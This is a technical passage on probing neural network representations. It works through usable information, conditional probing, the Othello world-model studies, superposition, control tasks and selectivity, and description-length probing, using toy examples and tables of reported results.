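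The toy network is small enough for an exact calculation. On the first layer, a logistic reader gives each input a score s = w₁a + w₂b + k and converts it into a probability that the bits differ. Its loss is log₂(1 + e^(−s)) when they do differ and log₂(1 + e^s) when they don't. The scores of (0, 1) and (1, 0) have the same sum as the scores of (0, 0) and (1, 1), so both pairs have the same average score, m. Both loss functions curve upwards, which means that moving a pair's scores away from m in opposite directions can only raise its average loss. The reader therefore does best by giving every input the score m, with an average loss of

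½ log₂(1 + e^(−m)) + ½ log₂(1 + e^m)

This is lowest at m = 0, where it equals one bit. The entropy of the XOR is also one bit, so the usable information is 1 − 1 = 0.

A logistic reader can reach 75 percent accuracy on this layer even though the layer has zero usable information for it. The rule "the bits differ if a + b is above 0.5" is wrong for only one of the four inputs, (1, 1). But (1, 1) also has the highest score, so a logistic reader that follows the rule is most confident where it is wrong. With s = a + b − 0.5, its loss is 0.68 bits on each of the three inputs it classifies correctly and 2.45 bits on (1, 1). The average is 1.13 bits, which is worse than guessing.

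On the second layer, (a, b, ab), the reader can use the fact that

XOR = a + b − 2ab

If a linear reader sets s = c(a + b − 2ab − ½), the score is c/2 when the bits differ and −c/2 when they don't. The loss on every input is log₂(1 + e^(−c/2)), which falls towards zero as c grows and is below 0.0001 bits at c = 20. The usable information is therefore the full bit. Mutual information is one bit at both layers, and multiplying a by b made that bit available to a linear reader.

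### What a layer adds to a baseline

Researchers often take the score of a probe on a layer and subtract the score of a probe on a simpler baseline, such as a fixed vector for each word. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, show how this can mislead. Suppose a layer held only what context adds about a word's part of speech, and nothing about the word itself. Most words have one usual part of speech, so a probe on this layer would do worse than a probe on the word alone. The difference would be negative even though the layer contains exactly the information the baseline lacks.

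Their remedy, *conditional probing*, gives the baseline B to both probes. One probe receives B together with the layer's vector, and the other receives B together with a row of zeros. The difference between their cross-entropies estimates

I_V(R → Z | B) = H_V(Z | B) − H_V(Z | B, R)

In the toy network, let the baseline be (a, b) and the addition be the product ab. A linear reader gets 0 bits about the XOR from (a, b) and 0.31 bits from ab alone, so simple subtraction assigns 0.31 bits to the product. The same reader gets one bit from all three numbers together, so conditional probing assigns the full bit to the product.

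The true conditional value cannot be negative, because a reader that has both B and R can ignore R. Simple subtraction doesn't guarantee this, and it gave Pimentel and colleagues negative gains.

Hewitt and colleagues applied conditional probing with linear probes to ELMo and to RoBERTa, a transformer similar to BERT, using each network's context-free input layer as the baseline. For coarse part-of-speech tags in ELMo, simple subtraction gave 0.20 bits at the first contextual layer and 0.16 at the second, while conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. About half of the apparent decline was a loss of information already available from the input layer. In RoBERTa, simple subtraction suggested that part-of-speech information fades in the later of its twelve layers, but conditional probing showed that the part that comes from context remains usable much deeper. The correction mattered less for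 other properties. It reduced the differences between layers for dependency labels and left the trends for named entities and sentiment unchanged.

### The choice of reader

The main objection to all this is that whoever chooses V decides the verdict. Even the word "linear" doesn't settle the matter. On the toy network's first layer, the logistic reader gets 0 bits about the XOR. Another reader might check whether a + b is above 0.5 and then assign one fixed probability on each side of the threshold. Below the threshold it can be certain that the bits are equal, and above it the bits differ with probability 2/3, so this reader gets 0.31 bits. A probe with just two hidden neurons can get the full bit, because

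XOR = ReLU(a + b) − 2 ReLU(a + b − 1)

The same problem affects comparisons between networks. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) finds that two representations can appear different with a restricted reader and equivalent with a more expressive one.

Xu and colleagues consider it an advantage that their theory makes the assumption explicit. Hewitt and colleagues decline to say which family V is correct, and treat the choice as a hypothesis about the form in which a layer holds a variable. A probing result is then clear because it either confirms or fails to confirm a stated hypothesis. But treating the choice this way doesn't explain why the word "encodes" should apply to linear forms in particular.

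The next-layer argument offers only a limited explanation. A transformer layer usually contains a block with its own hidden layer, which could compute the XOR from (a, b) by the formula above. In a network with dozens of layers, a variable that needs one hidden layer to read is therefore only slightly less accessible than a linearly readable one. Elhage and colleagues accept that networks can build nonlinear representations and read them over several layers, but offer only the intuition that this is generally inefficient.

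Alain and Bengio had a practical reason for using linear probes, which is that training one is a convex problem with no poor local minima. They called multilayer probes premature partly because training them is not convex. Convexity is a good reason to trust a linear probe's score, but it has no bearing on what the network encodes. Together, the defences justify treating a linear reader's success as informative, but they give much less support to treating its failure as informative.

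### The Othello-playing network

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move flips the opposing discs it traps in a line. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT-style network to predict legal moves from 20 million randomly generated games. The network received only lists of moves, not board positions. Its top prediction was illegal 93 percent of the time before training and 0.01 percent of the time after.

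Li and colleagues then probed its activations for whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20 percent of the squares wrong at every layer, while probes with one hidden layer got as few as 1.7 percent wrong. They concluded that if the network represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear form.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same network with different labels. They labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the current player and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent, so every disc's label swaps each turn. The table shows the best accuracy at any layer in their comparison.

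| Labels | Probe | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | Linear | 75.0% |
| Black, white, empty | One hidden layer | 98.7% |
| Mine, yours, empty | Linear | 99.6% |

The toy network explains the pattern. A disc is white if it is "mine" on white's turn or "yours" on black's turn, so its colour is the XOR of the relative label and the turn. A linear reader can't compute that from those two alone.

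The score of about 75 percent also makes sense. Li and colleagues report that always guessing "empty" is wrong for 47 percent of squares, so a probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest at random would be right about 76 percent of the time.

Further evidence supports the relative labels. Some of the network's attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier moves, draw only on the current player's moves, and others only on the opponent's. Nanda and colleagues also pushed the activations along the probe's directions for "mine" and "yours" to flip a disc, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the change, so the network's later computation depends on the information that these directions carry. *Revisiting the Othello World Model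 Hypothesis* (2025) used different methods to test other language models trained on Othello moves, and also found evidence that they learn the board.

Li and colleagues were right that black and white were not linearly decodable, even though the board was, as Nanda and colleagues found. A representation is linear or nonlinear with respect to a particular variable, so a failed linear probe may mean only that the researcher picked the wrong variable. Nanda and colleagues also give the example of a neuron that holds the square of a distance in a network that computes gravity. The neuron would represent distance nonlinearly, but it would linearly represent distance squared, which is the quantity in Newton's law.

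A researcher who is free to relabel and tries enough variables will eventually find one that a linear probe can read, so a new label needs evidence beyond the probe's score. In the Othello case, that evidence came from changing the activations.

### Why a failed linear probe does not show absence

A linear probe can fail even if it targets the right variable and the layer gives that variable its own direction. This can happen under *superposition*, Elhage and colleagues' term for when a layer represents more concepts than it has dimensions. In one of the small networks they trained, five rarely active concepts shared a two-dimensional layer, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

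Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims that researchers often treat as one. *Linear representation* means that the layer adds up one direction uᵢ for each concept, multiplied by the concept's value zᵢ:

h = z₁u₁ + z₂u₂ + … + zₘuₘ

*Linear accessibility* means that each concept also has a probe vector vᵢ whose weighted sum of the activations comes close to zᵢ. That weighted sum is

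vᵢ · h = zᵢ(vᵢ · uᵢ) + the sum of zⱼ(vᵢ · uⱼ) over all other concepts j

The second part is *interference* from the other active concepts. With more concepts than dimensions, no choice of probes can remove all of it.

Take the pentagon and call its concepts A, B, C, D and E in order around the circle, each with a direction of length 1 and each either on or off. A probe that points along A's direction gives these readings:

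| Active concepts | Reading |
|---|---|
| A | 1.00 |
| A and C | 0.19 |
| A and D | 0.19 |
| None | 0.00 |
| B | 0.31 |
| B and E | 0.62 |

If at most one concept is active at a time, any threshold between 0.31 and 1 detects A perfectly. If two can be active, no linear probe can do so, whatever its direction. The midpoint of the vectors for "A and C" and "A and D" lies on the straight line between the vectors for "none" and "B and E". A probe that classified all four correctly would have to put this midpoint above its threshold, because both A vectors are above it, and also below its threshold, because the other two are below it. All sixteen combinations of up to two concepts still produce different vectors, so a lookup table could recover A without error. The layer represents A linearly and contains all the information about it, but A is not linearly accessible.

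The same geometry can make a probe look better than it is. Suppose the training data contain only single concepts and neighbouring pairs, such as A with B. A threshold of 0.65 then separates the examples perfectly, but it misses A when A first occurs with C. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues produced this kind of failure in synthetic data by withholding certain combinations of concepts during training (*Stop Probing, Start Coding*, 2026). With up to 500 concepts, linear probes reached an accuracy of 0.83 on the new combinations. A nonlinear method that learns the directions and then searches for a few active concepts to explain each vector reached 0.92.

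The number of dimensions a linear reader needs depends on how many concepts are active at once. With m concepts of which at most k are active, nonlinear methods can recover all of them from roughly k log(m/k) dimensions. Garg and colleagues prove that linear recovery of every possible combination needs on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k) dimensions, and that allowing the probe a constant and an activation function hardly helps. For a million concepts with 100 active, Barin-Pacela and colleagues calculate that a nonlinear reader needs about 920 dimensions and a linear one 20,000. A typical layer with 4,096 dimensions falls between the two. These figures leave out constants that the theorems do not specify, so they show how the requirements grow but do not give the limit for an actual model.

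They also describe the worst case. Two random directions in d dimensions overlap by about 1/√d. If all k active concepts interfere in the same direction, the total is about k/√d, and keeping it small takes a number of dimensions proportional to k². Usually some of the interference is positive and some negative, so the total is only about √(k/d), and a number proportional to k is enough. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, turns this into a guarantee for random directions. Without noise, all readings are within ε of the true values, except with probability δ, if

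d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ)

For a million concepts, an error of at most one half and a failure rate of 1 percent, the formula gives about 15,300 dimensions when 100 concepts are active and about 3,800 when 25 are. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so smaller layers may also work. But real directions aren't random. Vompa notes that concepts that often occur together, such as "Christmas" and "December", can have similar directions. This helps a linear reader with familiar combinations but may not help with unusual ones such as "Christmas in July".

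So far there is little evidence that superposition defeats linear probes on real language models. Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared linear probes with a nonlinear method on eight text-classification datasets, using activations from Google's Gemma-2-2B. The linear probes averaged 95.6 percent and the nonlinear method averaged 95.8. However, these tests do not withhold any combinations of concepts, and the researchers know of no public natural-language benchmark that does. A failed linear probe on a real model therefore leaves several explanations open, including absence of the variable, superposition, a nonlinear form, a badly chosen label and too little training data.

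### What a more expressive probe would show

A stronger probe might find information that linear probes miss, but the usual objection is that its success would be weaker evidence about the network. As V grows, usable information approaches mutual information, which the invertibility theorem fixes in advance. Hewitt and colleagues point out that an unlimited reader could learn as much from an arbitrary numbering of sentences as from BERT's vectors.

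Probes with one hidden layer are far from that extreme. On an untrained copy of the Othello network, Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes got at least 25.4 percent of the squares wrong, hardly better than the linear probes' 26.7 percent. On the trained network, the nonlinear probes got only 1.7 percent wrong, so their success depended on something that training produced.

But the nonlinear probe's score didn't show what the network encoded. If the network represents the board in terms of "mine" and "yours", as the later experiments indicate, the probe itself had to combine those labels with whose turn it was to get black and white. A researcher who relied on its 98.7 percent accuracy would have concluded that the network tracked colours, and would have had no reason to look for the simpler encoding that the linear probe found.

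## Control tasks: separating the representation from what the probe learned

A probe's score depends on how much the probe can learn by itself as well as on the representation it is given. Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to estimate the probe's contribution. They train the same kind of probe a second time, on random labels that the network could not have learned, and compare the two scores.

### Building a control task

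For part-of-speech tagging, the researcher starts with a list of every *word type* in the corpus, meaning every distinct word. For each type, she draws one of the 45 tags at random, in proportion to how often the real tags occur. She then relabels the corpus so that every occurrence of a word gets that word's random tag. If she draws "preposition" for *love*, it is labeled a preposition in both "love is blind" and "greed can blind love". She then trains a new probe on the same vectors with the new labels.

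Knowledge of English doesn't help with this task, because even words that behave alike in sentences, such as *love* and *hate*, have tags chosen independently at random. The probe has to identify the word from its vector and output the tag paired with that word in training. For a word that never occurred in training, it can be right only by chance. The best possible score is therefore the share of test words that also occurred in training, plus the share of unseen words tagged correctly by chance.

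*Selectivity* is the difference between the two scores:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang built a second control task for *dependency edge prediction*, in which a probe identifies the word that each word in a sentence depends on. They randomly assigned each word type one of three rules: always choose the word itself, the first word in the sentence, or the last. They could not use a fixed position as a random label because sentences vary in length.

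### Results on ELMo

The table shows percent accuracy on ELMo's first contextual layer, with no measures to limit memorization. The bilinear probe extends the linear probe to pairs of words. It scores each pair by multiplying the two words' vectors through a single weight matrix.

| Task | Probe | Real labels | Control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
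| Part of speech | One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Dependency edges | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency edges | One hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

The two tagging probes are almost equally accurate on real tags, but the one with a hidden layer is far better at memorizing random ones. Their sizes help explain this. ELMo's vectors have 1,024 entries, so a linear probe for 45 tags has about 46,000 weights. The other probe has a hidden layer of 1,000 units, which gives it more than a million weights. Even the linear probe memorizes enough to score 71.2 percent on random tags, partly because a small number of common words make up much of any English text.

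Hewitt and Liang then looked for ways to limit memorization without losing real accuracy. Shrinking the hidden layer worked well for tagging, cutting control accuracy from 92.8 to 80.6 but real accuracy only from 97.3 to 97.2. Training on fewer sentences also helped with tagging, presumably because a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a long list of exceptions, but it badly hurt accuracy on dependency edges. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, was more useful for dependency edges. It raised the selectivity of the probe with one hidden layer from −0.7 to 6.2 and lowered real accuracy from 92.3 to 90.5.

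Dropout, which switches off random activations during training, was the most popular way to regularize probes. It made the bilinear probe much more selective (16.7) and the linear one slightly more selective (29.8), but it made the tagging probe with one hidden layer slightly less selective. Stopping training early did little to improve selectivity on tagging. Even after tuning, the linear and bilinear probes were the most selective, though probes with hidden layers could still be more accurate on dependency edges. Hewitt and Liang infer that a bilinear probe cannot extract some of ELMo's information about sentence structure, and they accept that a researcher may sometimes want the more flexible probe.

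### Which layer is better at parts of speech?

Earlier studies had found that probes tag words slightly more accurately from ELMo's first contextual layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang repeated the comparison with control tasks and added an *untrained baseline*, which runs ELMo's context-free word vectors through recurrent layers with random weights. These layers mix in information about neighbouring words without any training. The control scores in this table can be calculated from the other two columns.

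| Vectors, with a linear probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained contextual layers | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The first layer has the highest accuracy, and the second is barely ahead of random weights. With a one-hidden-layer probe, the second layer falls slightly behind random weights, at 97.0 percent against 97.1. The second layer has the highest selectivity of the three, but a researcher who looked only at accuracy might conclude that it had learned nothing about parts of speech.

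Hewitt and Liang explain the reversal by word identity. Most words have one usual tag, so a probe that can identify the word can already predict the tag fairly well. Words are easier to identify from the first layer's vectors because that layer is nearer to the input. They are harder to identify from the second layer, yet the probe does almost as well there, so it must be relying more on something the network computed.

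This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The second layer's advantage of 5.4 points comes entirely from a lower control score, which drops by 6.0 points while the real score drops by 0.6. This shows that a linear probe is worse at memorizing random tags from the second layer, but not how much either probe relied on memorized words to predict real tags. A probe that can memorize may not need to if the real tags follow a simpler rule. Comparing the two layers on words that never occurred in training would be a more direct test.

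The pattern also doesn't hold for every probe, although Hewitt and Liang describe it as consistent across all of theirs. On dependency edges, the bilinear probe was slightly more selective on the first layer (6.7) than on the second (6.2).

Pimentel and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the comparison with random weights. They argue that if a probe with one hidden layer performs about equally well on ELMo's second layer and an untrained one, researchers should use a stronger probe, and that the linear probe's result shows only that the information may be more accessible in ELMo. But Hewitt and Liang were trying to measure accessibility, and a perfect probe would not show that difference.

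### Lookup tables, ambiguity and memorization

Pimentel and colleagues also criticize the design of control tasks. They point out that the best possible solution is a lookup table with no learned weights, which returns the tag a word had in training, or the most common tag if the word is new. If 3 percent of the test words are new and the most common tag is right for 15 percent of those, the table scores 97 + 0.45, or about 97.5 percent.

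Hewitt and Liang designed the control task so that only memorization could solve it. The lookup table would do worse on real tags than on this task, because it has only one entry for an ambiguous word such as *love*, so its selectivity would be negative. A selectivity near zero therefore need not mean that the probe found nothing in the vectors, because the random task can be easier than the real one. This probably partly explains the selectivity of −0.7 on dependency edges, since a word's real parent changes from sentence to sentence while its random rule stays the same.

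Pimentel and colleagues also object that the control task has no ambiguity. The word *love* always gets the same tag, so they consider the task trivial and unlike natural language. This matters little when comparing two probes on the same vectors, since both are trained on the same random task, but it matters more when comparing selectivity between languages or properties, which differ in how ambiguous their words are. The control also doesn't measure a probe's ability to memorize tags that depend on context, such as that *love* is a verb after *can* and a noun after *of*. Wang and colleagues, who define decodability as selectivity in their Pythia study, deal with part of this problem. When they probe for a statistic of two or three successive tokens, they draw one random label for each pair or triple.

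Pimentel and colleagues' third complaint is that selectivity penalizes memorization, even though people memorize a great deal when they learn a language, starting with its words. But selectivity does not penalize the network's own memorization of word classes. If the network has learned that *the* and *a* are both determiners and has placed their vectors close together, the probe can cover both with one rule, which raises the real score but not the control score. Selectivity falls when a layer keeps individual words easy to tell apart. That is a strange reason to give a layer a lower score, since a network may need to distinguish the exact word it is processing from all others.

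The toy network is an extreme case. Treat its four inputs as four word types, and give each a random label by tossing a coin. There are sixteen equally likely labellings. On the first layer, (a, b), a linear probe can fit fourteen of them perfectly, and it gets three inputs out of four right on the other two, which are the XOR and its opposite. Its average control accuracy is

(14 × 100 + 2 × 75) / 16 = 96.9 percent

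On the second layer, (a, b, ab), the four vectors do not lie in a common plane, so a linear probe can fit all sixteen labellings, and its control accuracy is 100 percent. Its accuracy on the XOR is also 100 percent, so its selectivity is zero, even though the second layer made the XOR linearly readable and the first had not.

Selectivity is informative only if the corpus has many more word types than the probe can memorize. A linear probe for a yes-or-no variable can fit any labelling of d + 1 points in d dimensions, unless the points lie in a flat space of fewer dimensions, so the control task fails when there are too few types. The Penn Treebank has enough types, but a small set of hand-written test sentences with a few dozen different words does not, so low selectivity there would be uninformative.

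The two sides also disagree about what a selective probe's mistakes show. Hewitt and Liang examined the errors of ten probes of each kind and found that the less selective ones often labelled a singular proper noun ending in *-s*, such as *Dataproducts*, as plural. They suspect that a flexible probe detects "proper noun" and "looks plural" separately and combines them into a category that the network itself may not distinguish. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the more accurate probe misleads less often overall. The difference is small, with total accuracies of 97.3 and 97.2 percent, and neither side tested how the network itself treats such names.

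### Are random labels and altered representations equivalent?

Pimentel and colleagues proposed an alternative, the control function, which keeps the tags but replaces each word's contextual vector with a fixed one. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) argued in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* that control tasks and control functions are equivalent if both use cross-entropy instead of accuracy.

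They begin by defending the question that Pimentel and colleagues had called a false dichotomy, whether the representation encodes the structure or the probe has learned the task. With Z for the real tag, a probe's cross-entropy, including the penalty for its errors, is

H_q(Z | R) = H(Z) − I(Z; R) + penalty

A probe's loss can be low because the mutual information is high or because the penalty is small. Zhu and Rudzicz match these to the two halves of the question of whether the representation encodes the variable or the probe learned the task. This is a fair defence of the question if "or" allows both, since even a probe with no penalty needs information in the representation to reach a low loss.

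For the equivalence, let C be the random tag. The difference between the losses on the two tasks is

loss on C − loss on Z = [H(C) − I(C; R) + penalty for C] − [H(Z) − I(Z; R) + penalty for Z]

Zhu and Rudzicz assume that the random tags are independent of the representation, so that I(C; R) is zero. H(C) and H(Z) are constants, and the expression reduces to

I(Z; R) + penalty for C − penalty for Z + a constant

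On this account, the control task estimates mutual information with an error that depends on two penalties, and the error in Pimentel and colleagues' estimated gain has the same form.

However, the assumption is false for the control tasks that Hewitt and Liang built. Their random tag is a fixed function of the word, and the vector largely reveals the word. If it were independent of the vector, no probe could learn anything about it, whereas one of theirs got 92.8 percent right. Suppose instead that the vector identifies the word completely. Then I(C; R) equals H(C), the two cancel, and the difference becomes

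penalty for C − penalty for Z − H(Z | R)

The last term is the uncertainty about the tag that remains for an ideal reader, and it is the same for every network that never merges two inputs. Differences in selectivity between such networks therefore come from how much harder the random tags are for the probe to learn than the real ones. Selectivity measured this way is a measure of accessibility, not an estimate of mutual information, which makes it more useful than the equivalence would imply.

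The other half of the argument has the same flaw. It holds only if the altered representation carries no information about the tag, but Pimentel and colleagues' fixed word vectors keep most of that information, as the small gains over fastText showed.

Zhu and Rudzicz also compared the two criteria on multilingual BERT, with more than 10,000 settings of the probe and its training. If the criteria were equivalent, they should rank the settings in nearly the same order. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. Zhu and Rudzicz consider this high agreement because it is similar to the correlation between the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of a single criterion, which ranged from 0.06 to 0.18. But all of these correlations are weak, so matching them does not show that the two criteria agree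 closely. Belinkov reports in his review that the criteria are almost equivalent in theory and in practice, but neither the proof nor the data supports that for the controls as their inventors used them. Zhu and Rudzicz's broad advice to use some control instead of trusting the raw score still holds.

### A control score also depends on the network

An experiment with a different kind of probe shows the flaw in Hewitt and Liang's claim that only the probe itself can learn a control task. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) attached no classifier to the network. They gave GPT-2, an early left-to-right language model, a sentence followed by the word to be tagged, and took the tag from the model's prediction of the next symbol. They trained only a prefix, a sequence of 200 artificial tokens placed before the text to steer the model towards the task.

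To evaluate the method, they ran it on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, reasoning that a good probe should do badly when the network has learned nothing. They also used a control task that assigns each word a random tag. Accuracies are in percent.

| Network | Method | Real tags | Random tags | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 |
| Trained | Multilayer probe | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 |
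| Trained | Linear probe | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 |
| Random weights | Prompting | 13.14 | 7.66 | 5.48 |
| Random weights | Multilayer probe | 47.89 | 45.71 | 2.18 |
| Random weights | Linear probe | 38.84 | 35.76 | 3.08 |

On the random network, prompting hardly improves on always choosing the most common tag, which would be right 12.58 percent of the time. By this test, prompting learns the least by itself of the three methods. But it also has the lowest selectivity when the control task is run on the trained network, so it seems to learn the most. Li and colleagues resolved the conflict by running the control task on the random network too, where all three methods did much worse than on the trained one. The control score therefore depends on the representation as well as on the probe.

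This conclusion is right, and the ELMo results already suggested it, since the same linear probe had control scores from 65.2 to 75.7 on three sets of vectors. To predict random tags, a probe must tell words apart and know which tag goes with each word. It can only learn the pairings in training, but how easily it can tell the words apart depends on the vectors. A trained GPT-2 separates words in a form that all three methods can use, while a random one is much worse at this, even though in theory its vectors still identify the whole text.

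The prefix's failure on a random network doesn't make prompting the more trustworthy probe, because the method may simply need a working network. The prefix works by steering the network's own computation, and with random weights there is little to steer. Li and colleagues themselves suggest that noise in the random network prevents the prefix from learning. On the trained network, the prefix matched nearly three quarters of the words with arbitrary tags, so it can learn associations that the network never had.

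### What high selectivity supports

In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues still present selectivity as a test of encoding. They write that high selectivity indicates that the probe succeeds because the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". They recommend that every probing study report a control task.

The survey's recommendation is sound, but its interpretation goes too far. Hewitt and Liang's untrained baseline had a selectivity of 20.6 with a linear probe, so by the survey's rule, recurrent layers with random weights genuinely encode parts of speech. That selectivity must come from the word vectors those layers received from the trained ELMo. Selectivity therefore doesn't show whether a layer computed the information or passed it on from its input. *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a blog post that explains the method, describes its more modest original aim, which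 was to avoid *overestimating* how far a probe's accuracy reflects the representation.

The survey also describes the control as random labels assigned to inputs, whereas Hewitt and Liang gave each word type one label so that there would be something to memorize. If every example gets its own random label, whatever the probe memorizes in training is useless on new examples, and its control accuracy on them stays at chance. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports this result after shuffling labels between sequences. On a parity task with a baseline of 50 percent, control accuracy was between 49.8 and 50.2 percent, while the real probes scored almost 100, so subtracting the control score was the same as subtracting 50. Such a control can reveal a mistake in the experiment, such as test examples that leaked into training, but it doesn't measure the probe's capacity to memorize.

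High selectivity does not rule out shortcuts either. *Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations* (2025) uses shuffled labels and takes strong selectivity as a sign that models capture information and not surface correlations. But shuffling destroys surface correlations along with everything else. A probe that identifies questions by their question marks will do well on the real labels and at chance on the shuffled ones, so its selectivity will be high. Assigning one random tag per word type has the same problem, because a property that merely accompanies the real tag will not accompany the random one. Researchers who suspect a particular shortcut can build a control around it, as *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does by fixing one random label for each position in a chain of reasoning.

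With Hewitt and Liang's own design, high selectivity rules out the explanation that the probe's whole score comes from memorizing arbitrary word–tag pairs. On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe with the same training could fit such pairs for only 71.2 percent of words, compared with 97.2 percent for the real tags. The vectors must therefore be arranged so that a simple rule covers many words with the same tag. This is evidence of accessibility for that probe and that corpus. It does not show whether the arrangement comes from the context or from the word alone, whether training produced it in this layer, whether it follows parts of speech or something correlated with them, or whether the network uses it.

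Low selectivity rules out much less than high selectivity does. It shows that the probe could have reached its score by memorizing, but not whether it did. Selectivity is also hard to interpret without the real-task and control-task accuracies used to calculate it. In the GPT-2 experiment, the linear probe had by far the highest selectivity, 40.81, but the lowest accuracy on real tags.

For some questions, testing a probe only on words absent from its training data is a simpler safeguard. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count letters, does this and argues that it makes control tasks unnecessary. The argument holds for whole words, since memorizing the training words can't help a probe with new ones, but the probe might still memorize a suffix. This method also extends more easily than control tasks to whole sentences, for which, as Belinkov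 notes, it is unclear what should replace the word type.

Both safeguards still rely on a probe's final accuracy. A probe that learns the real tags from a few hundred examples can reach the same score as one that needs the entire corpus. Description length can detect this difference on the same control tasks.

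## Counting the effort a probe needs: description length and complexity

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) measure a probe's accuracy and effort together, in bits. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have a network's vectors for a corpus, but only Alice has the labels. She wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible, and the number she needs is their *description length*.

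Without a probe, Alice must spend log₂ K bits on each label, where K is the number of possible labels. For the 950,028 training words of the Penn Treebank and their 45 tags, this *uniform code* costs more than 5 million bits. If she and Bob share a probe, likely labels can have short codes and unlikely labels long ones. A label to which the probe gives probability q then costs −log₂ q bits, so the whole message costs

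−Σ log₂ q(zᵢ | hᵢ)

where zᵢ is the label of word i and hᵢ is its vector. This is the probe's cross-entropy loss, added up over all the words.

But Bob doesn't have Alice's trained probe, so the description length must include the bits needed to convey it. A probe that had memorized every label would let Alice send the labels with no additional bits, but she would still have to get its weights, which contain the labels, to Bob. Mutual information limits how much any code can save on average, so a short code requires the information to be present. It also requires a probe that takes few bits to describe or is quick to learn.

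### Paying for the probe's weights

The direct method is to send the weights first and then the labels. Alice and Bob agree in advance on a prior distribution α over the probe's weights θ and on a precision ε for each weight. With m weights, the prior gives a probability of about α(θ)εᵐ to the small box around θ, so sending θ takes −log₂(α(θ)εᵐ) bits. This is far too many bits for neural probes. Voita and Titov's main probe has two hidden layers of 1,000 units and about 2 million weights. At 16 bits each, the weights would take 33 million bits, about six times as many as sending the labels without a probe.

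Most weights don't need that much precision, because moving them slightly hardly changes the predictions. The *variational code* takes advantage of this. Alice learns a distribution β over the weights instead of a single setting, draws one setting θ from β at random, and sends it at the usual cost of −log₂(α(θ)εᵐ) bits. Once Bob has the labels, he can repeat the training, work out β, and recover the random bits that Alice used to make the draw, of which there are about −log₂(β(θ)εᵐ). Those bits could have carried a second message, so they count as a refund. The precision ε cancels, and the total is

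L = KL(β ‖ α) − average of Σ log₂ q_θ(zᵢ | hᵢ) over θ drawn from β

The first term is the average of log₂(β(θ)/α(θ)), the net number of bits needed to encode the weights. Suppose the prior for one weight is a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If β matches the prior for that weight, the weight adds no bits. If β puts the weight at 1 with a standard deviation of 0.01, it adds 6.6 bits. Training minimizes L, so specifying a weight is worthwhile only if it saves more bits on the labels than it adds. Voita and Titov chose a method whose priors favour removing whole units, so training also shows how large a probe the task needs.

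### Sending the labels in growing blocks

The *online code* never sends the weights. Alice and Bob agree on the type of probe, the random seed and the training procedure. Alice sends a first block of labels with the uniform code, and both of them train a probe on it. Because they start from the same seed and have the same data, they get identical probes. Alice uses this probe to encode the second block, both retrain on the two blocks together, and they continue until Bob has everything. With a first block of t₁ labels, the cost is

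L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ q(zᵢ | hᵢ) over all later labels

where q is always the probe trained on the blocks before the one that contains label i.

Take 16 yes-or-no labels, sent in blocks of 2, 2, 4 and 8, with invented losses:

| Labels in the block | Labels already sent | Bits per label | Bits for the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

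The total is 4.6 bits. If the labels had no pattern, no probe could beat one bit per label on average, and the total would be at least 16 bits. Suppose that on another layer the same probe learns more slowly, with losses of 1, 1, 0.6 and 0.1 bits per label. It ends up just as good, but the code takes 7.2 bits, because the length of the online code is in effect the area under the probe's learning curve.

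Voita and Titov also use the online code to estimate the probe's description length. If a probe trained on all 16 labels could encode them in 0.8 bits, the other 3.8 bits of the online code would come from not knowing the probe's weights in advance. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) attributes this interpretation to Blier and Ollivier and proves that the difference is an upper bound on a description length for the trained weights. That description length is relative to the weights the training procedure tends to produce, so it can change if the procedure does.

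### Real tags and random tags

Voita and Titov computed both codes for Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech tags and for the control task that gives each word type one random tag. Layer 0 is ELMo's context-free word layer, and layers 1 and 2 are its contextual layers. Each pair below lists the code length in kilobits for the real tags, then for the random tags.

| Layer | Accuracy, percent | Variational code | Online code |
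|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

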